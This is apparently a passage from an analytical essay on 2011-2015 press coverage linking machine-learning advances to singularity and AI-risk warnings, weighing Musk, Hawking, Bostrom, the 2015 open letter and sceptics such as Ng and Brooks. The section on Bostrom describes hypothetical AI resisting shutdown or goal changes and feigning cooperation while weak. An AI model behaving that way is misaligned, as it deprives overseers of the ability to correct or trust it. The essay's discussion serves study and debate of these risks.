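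Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* carried the headline "Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years". Benson's (2014) *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* gave the same timeframe, as did TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years*, which mentioned killing but not robots. Musk's comment mentions neither robots nor killing. It was already dramatic, since it mentions "digital superintelligences" that might escape into the internet, but the editors turned a risk within five to ten years into an event within five.

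The comment is hard to assess even in its original wording. Musk did not say how likely the danger was, what would count as seriously dangerous, or what was growing exponentially. He said he was not referring to narrow AI, and in the copy printed in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, he wrote "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that is not limited to particular tasks. This excludes most of the advances his readers could have looked up. DeepMind had published a program that learned seven Atari games, and Musk implied that there was more to see inside the company. As a former investor he may have seen it, but his readers could not check.

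### Hawking and Gates

The BBC broadcast a short interview with Hawking on 2 December 2014. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and the interviewer asked him about an upgrade to it. Machine-learning experts at the British company SwiftKey had helped to build the new software, which predicted his next word from the words he had used before, much as a phone does. In *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the BBC described this word prediction as technology that "learns how the professor thinks".

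Hawking said that such primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", because it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and slowly evolving humans could not compete. This is a short version of Good's argument. The speech software prompted the remark, but Hawking did not offer it as evidence, and he gave no date.

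Journalists added their own comparisons and evidence to Hawking's warning. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films. City AM's *Stephen Hawking* attributed to him a warning about a "robot revolution" and added, as proof that robots were getting smarter, that a program had passed the Turing test in June. The program was the chatbot Eugene Goostman, and the claim that it had passed was discredited within days. City AM had therefore supported Hawking's warning with an example that he had not cited and that showed little progress.

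The BBC also spoke to Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was more optimistic. He was more specific than Hawking about timing, expecting full AI within a few decades. He was betting that it would be a force for good, but he was about as uncertain as Hawking about the outcome and said that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them.

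On 28 January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he replied, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive "if we manage it well". A few decades later, he said, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not worried.

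In the same session, Gates predicted that computer vision, speech understanding and translation would be "very good" within ten years (Design News, 2015). He therefore expected the technologies in Microsoft's translation demonstrations to mature decades before the danger that concerned him, during the stage he thought should be positive. The Week's *Bill Gates* strengthened "concerned" to "a threat to humans", and The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) added the phrase "super robots". The Week also noted that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who had chaired the AAAI panel in 2009, had said a few days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk.

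The table shows what each speaker offered as technical grounds and whether the word "singularity" appears in the remarks.

| Statement | Advance cited | "Singularity" |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge centre, November 2012 | Automated trading, face recognition, faster chips | No, but "intelligence explosion" |
| Price, January 2013 | None | Yes, as another name for the explosion |
| Hawking and colleagues, May 2014 | Self-driving cars, Watson, phone assistants | Yes, with credit to Vinge |
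| Musk, June to October 2014 | None in particular | No |
| Musk, November 2014 | DeepMind's work, without details | No |
| Hawking, December 2014 | None | No |
| Gates, January 2015 | None for the danger itself | No |

Reporters sometimes introduced the word "singularity" themselves. Dataconomy presented Musk's deleted comment as part of a debate about "the singularity theory", which it described as the moment when software becomes self-aware. Musk's comment did not mention self-awareness, and Good's intelligence explosion does not require it.

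### The argument in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out in Britain in July 2014. The title of Brundage's later journal review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), sums up what Bostrom asked of his readers. According to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), the book had an "outsize" effect on the discussion, which some would call fear-mongering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had worked on the same questions for years. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) says that Musk's and Hawking's comments "seem to have been heavily informed" by the book.

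Bostrom's book clearly influenced Musk's warnings from August 2014 onwards. But the scientists' article and Musk's CNBC interview came out before the book, and Price had already described much of its central worry in January 2013. Bostrom combined and sharpened an argument that was already circulating.

This view begins with the claim that capability does not imply good goals. Bostrom argued that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. For example, a chess program searches for moves that lead to a win, but if a programmer reverses one sign in the scoring, it will search just as skilfully for moves that lead to a loss, however strong the program is.

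One objection is that a truly intelligent machine would recognize an absurd goal and give it up. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understands morality will want to act on it. Bostrom answered by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine with enough of that skill would be dangerous whether or not it counted as wise. It might understand what people value without valuing it.

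The thesis implies only that bad combinations are possible. They become likely if goals are hard to specify. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, emphasised this part of the argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Lanier in the same Edge discussion that had briefly carried Musk's comment. He pointed out that a program told to maximise something will often push everything its instructions leave out to an extreme.

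Suppose a program divides 100 units of electricity between a furniture factory and a town, and its only goal is to make as many chairs as possible. Each unit makes three chairs, so the factory gets all 100 units and the town gets none. The programmers then change the goal to give the program one point for each chair and one point for each unit that goes to the town. A unit is worth three points at the factory and one in the town, so the town still gets nothing. The goal has to include everything people care about and also have the right weights or limits.

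Capable machines with very different goals would have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Money, energy and computing power help with making chairs, proving theorems or curing cancer. Staying switched on also helps, because a machine can't pursue its goal after people turn it off. A machine would resist having its goal changed too, because the change would be a loss by the standard of its present goal. It could behave in all these ways without an instinct for survival or a wish for power. Price's essay describes a version of this in its "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals such as making furniture that discover how much more they could produce by seizing the resources people live on.

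Bostrom argued that while a machine is weak, its best strategy may be to cooperate, since people would shut it down if it openly resisted. If the machine can work this out, its good behaviour in the laboratory is little evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. The argument did not apply to the systems in the news between 2011 and 2014, such as speech recognisers, because none of them modelled their own situation.

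The remaining step concerns speed. If machines improved slowly, people could notice bad goals and correct them. Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

Effort is the skilled work of making the system more capable, and difficulty is how much of that work each further gain requires. As long as people do most of the work, effort grows only as fast as they add to it. Once the system does most of it, effort grows with the system's capability, and the pace of further gains depends on how the difficulty changes.

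The table assumes that effort is proportional to capability, and that capability starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

| As capability doubles, the next gain becomes | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as difficult | 1.10 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Twice as difficult | 1.10 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| No more difficult | 1.11 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Half as difficult | 1.11 | 2.0 | 10 |

In the last row, capability is 1/(1 − 0.1t) after t years and becomes infinite in year ten. This is the same kind of curve as y = 1/x, Kurzweil's example of a true mathematical singularity. A real machine would reach some limit first, but by then it might be far beyond human ability. After one year, the rows are nearly the same. Bostrom thought a rapid rise was likely once machines were doing most of the work, but he did not claim to know which row was right.

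### Which steps needed machine learning

Someone could have argued for the orthogonality thesis in 1965, and the argument does not depend on the network that learned to respond to cats. DeepMind's program illustrates the thesis on a small scale, because it used the same learning method to maximize a different score in each of seven games. It would have optimized for the lowest score in the same way if its developers had set that goal. But a program that plays *Breakout* cannot show whether skill and goals would still be separate in a machine that can read moral philosophy.

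The advances gave even less support to instrumental convergence. Watson, the cat network and Microsoft's recogniser turned an input into an output and then stopped. DeepMind's program did act over time to reach a goal, but only within a game, where it could not take over more computers or prevent anyone from switching it off. Bostrom was writing about machines that can reason about their own circumstances, so neither the program's success nor its lack of harmful behaviour tests his argument.

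Deep learning had produced large gains in speech, vision and drug discovery with the same basic method. This suggests that there were fewer separate problems to solve than most researchers had expected, so further progress might be easier and faster than if each ability needed its own long research programme. The evidence is indirect, because people had designed all of these systems and no published result measured how hard it would be for machines to design better machines.

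The step about dates depends most on recent results, and Bostrom's argument does not supply it. Musk based his timeframe of five to ten years on what he thought was happening at DeepMind. His claim that progress was nearly exponential was not part of the standard case either. The first correction in MIRI's reply to the Edge discussion reads, "We don't think AI progress is 'exponential'". Even if Musk was completely wrong about the pace, the other steps would be unaffected. Without those steps, fast progress would not be a reason to fear the result.

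### The open letter and Musk's grants

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark helped to found, held its first conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of 2015. Hawking and Musk were on its scientific advisory board. The institute circulated an open letter on AI among the participants and published it on 12 January, with over 150 signatures. Besides Hawking and Musk, the signatories included Russell, the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and Russell's co-author on the field's standard textbook.

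The letter recommends research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want them to do. It states that research on the effects of AI had become timely because of recent successes in tasks such as speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and question answering, the same advances cited in the singularity stories. It does not use the word "singularity" or predict when human-level AI will arrive.

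In a twelve-page document, Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, sorted the work into four kinds of problem. They summed up verification as "Did I build the system right?", validity as "Did I build the right system?" and control as "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The fourth, security, is about attacks from outside. Musk's murderous spam program would pass verification because it follows its instructions exactly, but it would fail on validity, and whether anyone survived would depend on control. Most of the document is about nearer problems, such as lost jobs, autonomous weapons, privacy, and whether a self-driving car should accept a high chance of a minor accident to avoid a low chance of a serious one. It ends with a passage from Horvitz, who treated whether people could "lose control of AI systems via the rise of superintelligences" as a question worth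 studying.

One sentence in the letter comes almost unchanged from the scientists' article of May 2014. Both say that civilisation is a product of human intelligence and that nobody can predict what people might achieve when AI magnifies that intelligence. The article adds that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the letter says that researchers should avoid "potential pitfalls".

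The headlines were closer in tone to the article. The Financial Times reported that scientists and investors "warn on AI", and Wired that AI "Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds". BBC News said experts had pledged to "rein in AI research", although they had asked for more of it. The Guardian more accurately reported a call for research to avoid AI "pitfalls".

Tegmark had deliberately kept the wording mild so that people who feared superintelligence could sign alongside people such as Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought one-sided coverage of the risks was hurting the field's reputation. Etzioni did sign, so the signatures are good evidence that many AI researchers wanted work on safety, but very poor evidence that they shared Hawking's fear or accepted Musk's dates.

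Within days of the letter's publication, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research of this kind. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) mentioned the donation in brackets. In July 2015 the institute divided about $7 million, most of it from Musk, among 37 projects. This was a considerable sum for a field that the four scientists had said had little serious research outside a few institutes. The money probably did more to make the subject respectable than Musk's remark about "summoning the demon".

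### Physicists, businessmen and computer scientists

The most common complaint about these warnings was that the people giving them did not work on AI. On 4 February 2015, Bloomberg asked in a headline whether Musk was right about AI and answered, "Researchers Don't Think So". Hawking and two of his three co-authors were physicists, Price and Bostrom were philosophers, and Musk and Gates ran or had run companies. The press made the imbalance look worse by crediting only Hawking in the headline of the May 2014 article, though a leading AI researcher had co-written it.

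Russell is an obvious counterexample to the complaint. He had spent his career in the field and held that the danger came from machines that were very good at pursuing badly chosen goals. Norvig, the DeepMind founders and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel with Horvitz, also signed the letter. Shane Legg, one of those founders, had given a stronger warning years earlier. He discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 thesis, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Signing the letter is much weaker evidence of concern, because the letter requested research and Etzioni signed it too.

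The complaint matters more for some claims than for others. Building speech recognisers is no special preparation for judging whether intelligence guarantees good goals, which is partly a philosophical question. But a researcher's knowledge counts for a good deal in predicting whether something seriously dangerous will happen within five or ten years, because that depends on the state of the technology. Musk's deleted comment is the only one of these warnings with a date that close, and he had less technical training in AI than almost anyone who signed the letter.

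## The view that the advances were narrow engineering

Many of the people who built learning systems thought that both the optimists and the alarmists had misunderstood those systems. In December 2014, at the banquet after NIPS, the main annual machine-learning conference, a few researchers discussed how the publicity might affect their work. One of them, Neil Lawrence, later wrote that Musk's talk of AI as a demon had seemed ridiculous to people in speech and object recognition, who were still making only faltering progress towards machine perception. The group differed on which issues mattered, but all agreed that researchers should join the debate, since otherwise somebody else would speak for them.

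In *AI and ML Futures 4* (2016), Lawrence admitted that his community's reaction, including his own, sometimes varied "between incredulity and ridicule". But many of the sceptics gave reasons. Motherboard contrasted the warnings of Musk and Hawking with the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought everyone should "chill", and judged that Brooks had made an excellent case. He and the other sceptics made several separate arguments, some much better than others.

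### What pattern recognition leaves out

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, accepted the results in his reply to Markoff's front-page story in November 2012. But he called deep learning only one part of an intelligent machine because deep networks had no obvious way to represent causes or draw logical conclusions.

Suppose 100 people took a painkiller this morning and 80 of them have a headache, while only 10 of another 100 who took nothing have one. A program that predicts a headache for everyone who took a painkiller, and no headache otherwise, is correct for 170 of the 200 people, or 85%. But if the program used the same pattern to give advice, it would tell people to avoid painkillers. More data of the same kind would make the 85% estimate more precise but wouldn't improve the advice, because the data don't show whether painkillers cause headaches or headaches lead people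 to take painkillers.

Some leading machine-learning researchers shared this concern. At a meeting in New York in January 2016, Bernhard Schölkopf stressed the importance of causal reasoning in intelligence, according to *AI and ML Futures 4*.

Brooks, whose former company iRobot built the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, made a similar point in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), apparently with Google's cat network in mind. He wrote that deep learning might find a category that correlates with cats without "knowing" what a cat is, or that cats are much more like dogs than like salamanders. The salamander is a poor example, because a network with features for fur and ears will probably give similar values to pictures of cats and dogs, and different values to pictures of salamanders. But the network represents only how similar the pictures are, which isn't enough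 to infer that kittens, like puppies, drink milk. Brooks added that such a program cannot explain how it knows something, when the knowledge applies, or what would follow if it were false.

In *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, Gomes (2014) asked Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, whether computers were close to seeing as well as people. Jordan said that programs could name the object in a picture, but that people can also cope with cluttered scenes and infer what would happen if they sat on something. He compared claiming that computers had solved vision to claiming that Newton's apple had given us all of physics. He expected machine vision to keep improving and objected mainly to the word "revolutionary".

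Jordan also worried that people could not tell a program's good predictions from its bad ones. When a program searches enough patterns, some will fit the data by luck. Suppose a hospital has records of 20 patients, with 1,500 yes-or-no facts about each, none of them related to heart attacks. Any one fact has about a one-in-a-million chance (1/2²⁰) of matching the patients' heart attacks perfectly, so a false discovery is unlikely. But if the program also checks whether the two facts in each pair agree, it tries 1,124,250 pairs, and on average about one will fit all 20 patients. Jordan wanted error bars on every prediction, and thought it would take decades to develop proper engineering standards. Marcus, in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, also emphasised trust, and remarked that nobody would put a legal document into Google Translate and assume the translation was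 correct.

These are good reasons not to treat a traffic-sign score as a measure of general intelligence, but they are much less useful for predicting when machines will achieve it. If deep learning is one component of an intelligent machine, the date depends on how hard the others are to build, which we cannot learn from a list of missing parts. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, acknowledged considerable further progress in speech and image recognition but still held that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it. Better recognition could not refute this view, since he had never denied that recognition would improve.

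The computer scientist Mark Bishop went further. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a chapter answering Hawking, he used the analogy of an ape climbing trees to reach the moon. Each branch brings the ape closer, but it can never get there by climbing. Bishop thought computation was the wrong method altogether, on philosophical grounds that included the claim that computers lack consciousness. Readers who don't share those grounds learn little from the analogy, because it assumes, rather than shows, that deep learning is limited in the same way.

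### Useful results without understanding

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, disagreed with most AI researchers about the field's purpose. He wanted researchers to find out what thinking is. James Somers's profile of him in The Atlantic in November 2013 includes a passage, reprinted by Longreads, about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten Kasparov. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter asked, since its victory explained neither how people play nor how Kasparov sees a chessboard. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) quotes his complaint that very few people were interested in how human intelligence works.

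Some of the engineers more or less agreed. Peter Norvig of Google told Somers that Hofstadter had taken on a really hard problem and that he himself had probably wanted an easier one. Ferrucci, who had led the project behind Watson's quiz-show victory, said that people had been underestimating what goes on in the human brain since the 1950s. He therefore did not think that Watson, which some people cite as a sign of the singularity, had reproduced human thought.

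Hofstadter's argument shows that a program can produce good results without anything like understanding, but not that a machine needs understanding in his sense to surpass people. If a program designed better computers than any engineer could, it would start Good's intelligence explosion even if psychologists learned nothing from it.

Hofstadter's main example, Deep Blue, was also an old one. It searched through enormous numbers of chess moves and scored them by criteria its builders had largely chosen, while Google's network had formed its own features from video frames. In *Hofstadter's digital thoughts* (2013), Mind Hacks praised the profile but wondered what he thought of deep learning. He addressed the subject some years later, when he tested Google Translate.

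### How much the networks owe to the brain

Google had called its cat network a small "newborn brain", and Microsoft had described its recogniser as patterned after the human brain. Jordan told Gomes that the idea of neuroscience behind deep learning was "patently false". Statisticians had used the calculation inside each artificial neuron since the 1950s, under the name logistic regression. For example, a single unit that tells a spoken "yes" from a "no" by its hiss and hum is a logistic regression.

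The way the networks learn is even less brainlike. Jordan thought it pretty clear that the brain does not learn by passing errors backwards through layers. Real neurons also communicate in spikes, which deep networks lack. He described deep learning as largely a new name for neural networks, an idea from the 1960s that had already come back once in the 1980s. Convolutional networks, which were behind its main successes, dated from that earlier revival. When Jordan blamed the media for the misinformation, Gomes objected that academics are often desperate for coverage, and Jordan agreed that it was "a partnership."

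Jordan thought that neuroscientists would need decades or even hundreds of years to understand the brain's deep principles. If so, Kurzweil's plan to copy those principles by the end of the 2020s would fail. But Jordan also pointed out that the most successful training method had departed from how the brain works. If researchers can make progress without copying the brain, then not understanding it need not hold AI back for long. His argument therefore undercuts one reason for expecting human-level AI soon, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is far off.

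When Gomes asked Jordan what he would think of someone in Silicon Valley who believed in the singularity, he answered, "I luckily never run into such people." Pressed further, he said he would set aside his academic role and enjoy the conversation as he enjoys science fiction. He understood the singularity to be partly philosophy and partly literature, and had seen no ideas about algorithms come from it. This explains why he ignored it in his work, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong about where machine learning leads.

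Jordan came closer to disagreeing with Kurzweil and Vinge when he answered a question about the Turing test. He doubted there would ever be a single moment when people would want to say a new intelligent entity had entered the universe. He expected speech, vision and language abilities to accumulate slowly in the devices around us, and each generation to find them less surprising than the last. People who expect a singularity generally expect the changes to speed up, and Jordan gave no argument against that.

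Editors also exaggerated the sceptics' views. After IEEE Spectrum printed "Delusions of Big Data" above its interview with Jordan, he protested in a blog post, which Domagoj (2014) passed on to a university mailing list in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*. Jordan did not think big data was a delusion, and called it "a transformative topic".

### Machines without intentions

Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". He argued that a machine would be a threat only if it wanted to harm people, and that deep learning gives a machine no goals or wants. He said a malevolent AI would also have to understand the world, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have better hands or tools than they do.

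His best evidence was the Roomba, which he thought had perhaps more intention than any other robot. It cleans on a schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and avoids falling down steps. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt in the airflow, it circles until the sound dies down. But it treats a person like any other obstacle. It has no information that people exist, that they have anything to do with the dirt, or that it is in a house.

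Brooks wrote that nobody was seriously trying to put Watson's kind of knowledge into such a robot, because the technical problems were enormous. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had collected millions of handwritten logical sentences about everyday life, and a project at MIT had asked the public for more. Neither had produced a system with even a simple understanding of the world. Faster chips would not be enough either. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century, but engineers had only recently got one to land on a branch as a bird does, mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling.

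The philosopher John Searle objected more fundamentally to the idea that machines could have intentions. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he argued that computers have no consciousness, and so no real motives, and could not set out to destroy humanity of their own accord.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) replied that both men were criticizing a scenario from films. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at planning and prediction, which doesn't require a machine to feel anything. A chess program, for example, can beat a person without really wanting to win. The same post quotes Russell, for whom the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

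This reply shows that Searle's argument is no reason to feel safe, and it refutes the part of Brooks's argument about malice. Russell thinks a machine that treats a person like furniture is harmless only while it is as weak as a Roomba. But Brooks's other requirements still apply. To plan well in the real world, a machine must know a great deal about it, including about people, and in 2014 no robot did.

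### The people behind machine translation

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) thought the talk of machines taking over drew attention away from the people who made the machines work. *The Myth Of AI* uses translation as its main example. For about three decades, researchers had looked for a compact set of rules for translating one language into another. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results from a statistical method, which needs huge collections of human translations.

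Machine-translation systems need new examples constantly, because slang and the news change every day. Lanier said that companies were therefore collecting the work of millions of translators, without their knowledge and without paying them, and presenting the result as a freestanding machine. Translators' pay and prospects were falling, he argued, even though the new system could not run without them. He contrasted them with makers of buggy whips, who lost their trade because nobody needed their product any more.

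Much of this argument is about who should be paid and would apply whether or not a singularity was coming. But a program that recombines human translations needs people to keep translating, so its success is weak evidence that machines are about to surpass people. The argument works less well for other advances, such as DeepMind's program, which learned Atari games from the screen and the score, with no human play to copy.

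Lanier also believed that people overrate such systems because they can rarely compare a program's recommendations with what they would have chosen without it. He thought Netflix's recommendations mostly distracted viewers from how few films it had to stream. And when people choose what a program suggests, their choices become its data, so nobody can tell how much it is measuring their tastes rather than shaping them.

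Andrew Ng, who had led Google's cat project with Jeff Dean and was now chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, argued from machine translation that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview first published on the website Fusion, he said that English–Chinese systems had "read" practically all the parallel texts in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated far worse than people who had seen a small fraction of that text. He concluded that people must learn by a very different algorithm.

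Kurzweil had expected translation to keep improving as the databases grew. If the databases already held almost everything, they could not grow much more, so Ng's argument was a serious objection to Kurzweil's forecast. It did not settle whether or how soon researchers would find a better way of learning from the same texts.

### The damage from overpromising

Lanier compared belief in the singularity to religion because it has an end of days and a being with supreme power. He thought it gave the people who ran the biggest computers something like the position of priests. A belief can resemble a religion and still be true, so his objection to Kurzweil's curve is more useful. Nobody can predict when accelerating progress will reach human thought without knowing how far it has to go, and nobody knew that.

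His practical complaint was that exaggeration damages the field. When researchers or companies promise a fully self-driving car or a machine that can really hold a conversation, and the promise proves premature, funding disappears, startups collapse and people lose their careers in another AI winter. In a February 2015 interview, Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, also blamed hype for earlier funding collapses.

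Marcus had criticized the press for this a year earlier. In *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, published in The New Yorker, he wrote that, according to the New York Times, true AI was just around the corner. He listed the front-page article on deep learning, one about Watson's move into cooking, a cheerful post about quantum computing and another front-page story by Markoff, about "brainlike computers" that learn from experience. He had a point about the combined effect of these stories, though Markoff had reminded readers of the earlier disappointments in his deep-learning article.

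Jordan predicted a "big-data winter" within two to five years, but it did not come. In January 2016, chief executives and technology chiefs were telling the New York meeting that AI was central to their companies' strategies, and investment in machine learning kept growing for the rest of the decade. Earlier collapses gave researchers good reason to be careful about what they promised, but were less useful for predicting whether machine learning would disappoint its investors.

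### Overpopulation on Mars

The period's most famous dismissal of the danger appeared in Fusion's interview with Ng, published by 27 February 2015, when Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to it. Ng said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution in crowded colonies on Mars, which would be terrible, but that nobody could do anything productive about it now. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported the version that became a slogan: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

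Ng denied that his systems were on a path to consciousness and said he did not know how to do useful work on so remote a problem, but he did not claim that dangerous AI was impossible. He worried more about job losses in the meantime, which he expected to come much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he described the power of current AI as "automation on steroids".

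The table compares some expectations about timing. The events differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Who | What they were estimating | When |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan, October 2014 | Understanding the brain's deep principles | Decades or even hundreds of years |
| Brooks, November 2014 | AI that could be malevolent | "Most likely, centuries"; a lizard's level of intention in 30 years with spectacular luck |
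| Ng, February 2015 | AI that might "turn evil" | Perhaps hundreds or thousands of years; he said he did not know |
| The most-cited AI authors, 2013 survey | Machines that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person | Median answers: 10% likely by 2024, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The same | Thought the survey gave too little weight to late dates, even after 2100 |

Bostrom, whose book had caused much of the alarm, expected human-level AI somewhat later than many AI researchers did. MIRI used this to argue that the sceptics had confused how important a danger was with how soon it would arrive. Safe AI might take longer to develop than capable AI. If capable AI were 200 years away and safe AI 250, starting safety work early would be the obvious way to close the 50-year gap.

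MIRI also replied that uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive was no reason to be confident that it was far off. Brooks had cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and the predictions tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knew, but he had already written that malevolent AI would most likely take centuries, and he went on to tell everybody to relax. Sotala commented that this was odd, because the study was a reason to avoid confidence in either direction. MIRI gave the example of somebody in 1850 who, after so many failed attempts at flight, could reasonably have doubted that a heavier-than-air machine would fly within 60 years, but would have had no good reason to be sure that it was centuries away.

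Russell used nuclear physics to show how quickly a leading expert's confident denial can go out of date. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The example is hand-picked, however, and physicists still needed about nine years after Szilard's idea to build a working reactor.

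All this weakens the argument that there was plenty of time because AI systems were still narrow. Their narrowness describes the state of the field in 2014, not its rate of progress. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports that Russell thought research was accelerating and that senior researchers had become considerably more optimistic over the previous few years. He did not think anyone needed to prove that AI would end the world, and considered a convincing argument that the chance was more than infinitesimal to be enough, provided that something useful could be done.

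Ng's doubts about usefulness are harder to answer. MIRI's post quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observed that security research usually lags behind a new capability because nobody finds it interesting until the capability exists. MIRI took that as a reason to start early. But her observation also partly describes the difficulty Ng raised, since it is hard to test a safety measure for a machine that nobody knows how to build.

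Russell proposed changing the goal of AI research from intelligence alone to intelligence provably aligned with human values. He compared this to fusion research, in which containment is part of the job. According to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), he drafted that January's open letter, and the accompanying research included problems with existing systems. This partly answers Ng, because researchers can study how a program goes wrong when its instructions leave something out without waiting for superintelligence.

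The comparison with Mars also assumes a danger that gives plenty of warning, since a planet fills up slowly and its inhabitants can track their numbers. Bostrom feared a machine that might improve quickly and might behave well until it was powerful. If he was right, people could not wait for the problem to become visible. But if Ng was right that the technology would need several new ideas first, they would probably have some warning.

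### Dietterich and Horvitz

In October 2015, Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired its 2009 panel, took a middle position in Communications of the ACM. They wanted researchers to work on the risks of systems already in use or close to it, such as software errors, cyberattacks and machines that follow an instruction too literally. They also thought superintelligence and the possible loss of control deserved scholarly study. Horvitz's position had changed little since the 2009 panel, which was sceptical about an intelligence explosion but included some members who wanted more research.

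The rest of the field was moving towards the engagement Lawrence and his companions had wanted. At NIPS in December 2015, a symposium called *Algorithms Among Us* asked machine-learning researchers to consider privacy, military robots, employment and legal liability. Its organisers warned that the community had to take part in the public discussion "so as not to become the victim of it", as they thought genetic engineering had.

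The New York meeting followed a few weeks later, with Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell among the speakers. Lawrence complained that hardly anyone there mentioned data, although every recent advance depended on it. When some speakers talked grandly about using AI to tackle climate change, Dietterich pointed out that deep learning would not solve it. Lawrence agreed, because there is only one Earth to collect data from and the recent advances had not made it much easier to predict a complex system from scarce data. Dietterich had asked his colleagues three months earlier to take the long-term risks seriously, but he did not think this required overrating the current technology.

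## How often the press made the link, and why

Marcus, Lanier and LeCun complained about hype, but they argued from examples, which don't show how common it was. Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories that link machine learning to the singularity by name. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) comes closest. It studies how the New York Times wrote about AI over thirty years.

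### Thirty years of one newspaper

Ethan Fast was a researcher at Stanford University, and Eric Horvitz had chaired the AAAI panel in 2009. They collected everything the newspaper published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than 3 million articles. They split the articles into paragraphs and kept those containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left a little over 8,000. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph and rated how closely it related to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked boxes for particular hopes and concerns, such as better health care or loss of control.

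Fast and Horvitz averaged the workers' ratings of relevance and mood, but they accepted a hope or concern label if at least one worker had selected it. An article counted as voicing a concern if at least one of its paragraphs had that label, and the yearly figure is the share of that year's AI articles that voiced the concern.

AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell when the AI winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast wrote on HackerNoon that the share in 2016 was more than four times that of 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its level in the 1980s. Worries about ethics and jobs also grew, as did hopes for health care. Complaints that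 AI was progressing too slowly had peaked in 1988.

When the number of AI articles and the share that mention loss of control both rise, the number of mentions rises faster than either. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI in one year and two of them mention loss of control. If the number of AI articles quadruples and the share triples, 24 articles mention it. A regular reader sees the fear mentioned twelve times as often, even if optimistic articles still outnumber pessimistic ones by as much as before. This may be why researchers such as Lawrence noticed so much alarm in coverage that was mostly optimistic.

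Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise is unclear, but note that it followed a revival of neural networks and Markoff's front-page story about Horvitz's own panel. Watson's quiz-show victory, Google's cat network and the front-page article on deep learning all came after the rise had begun, so they could at most have helped sustain it.

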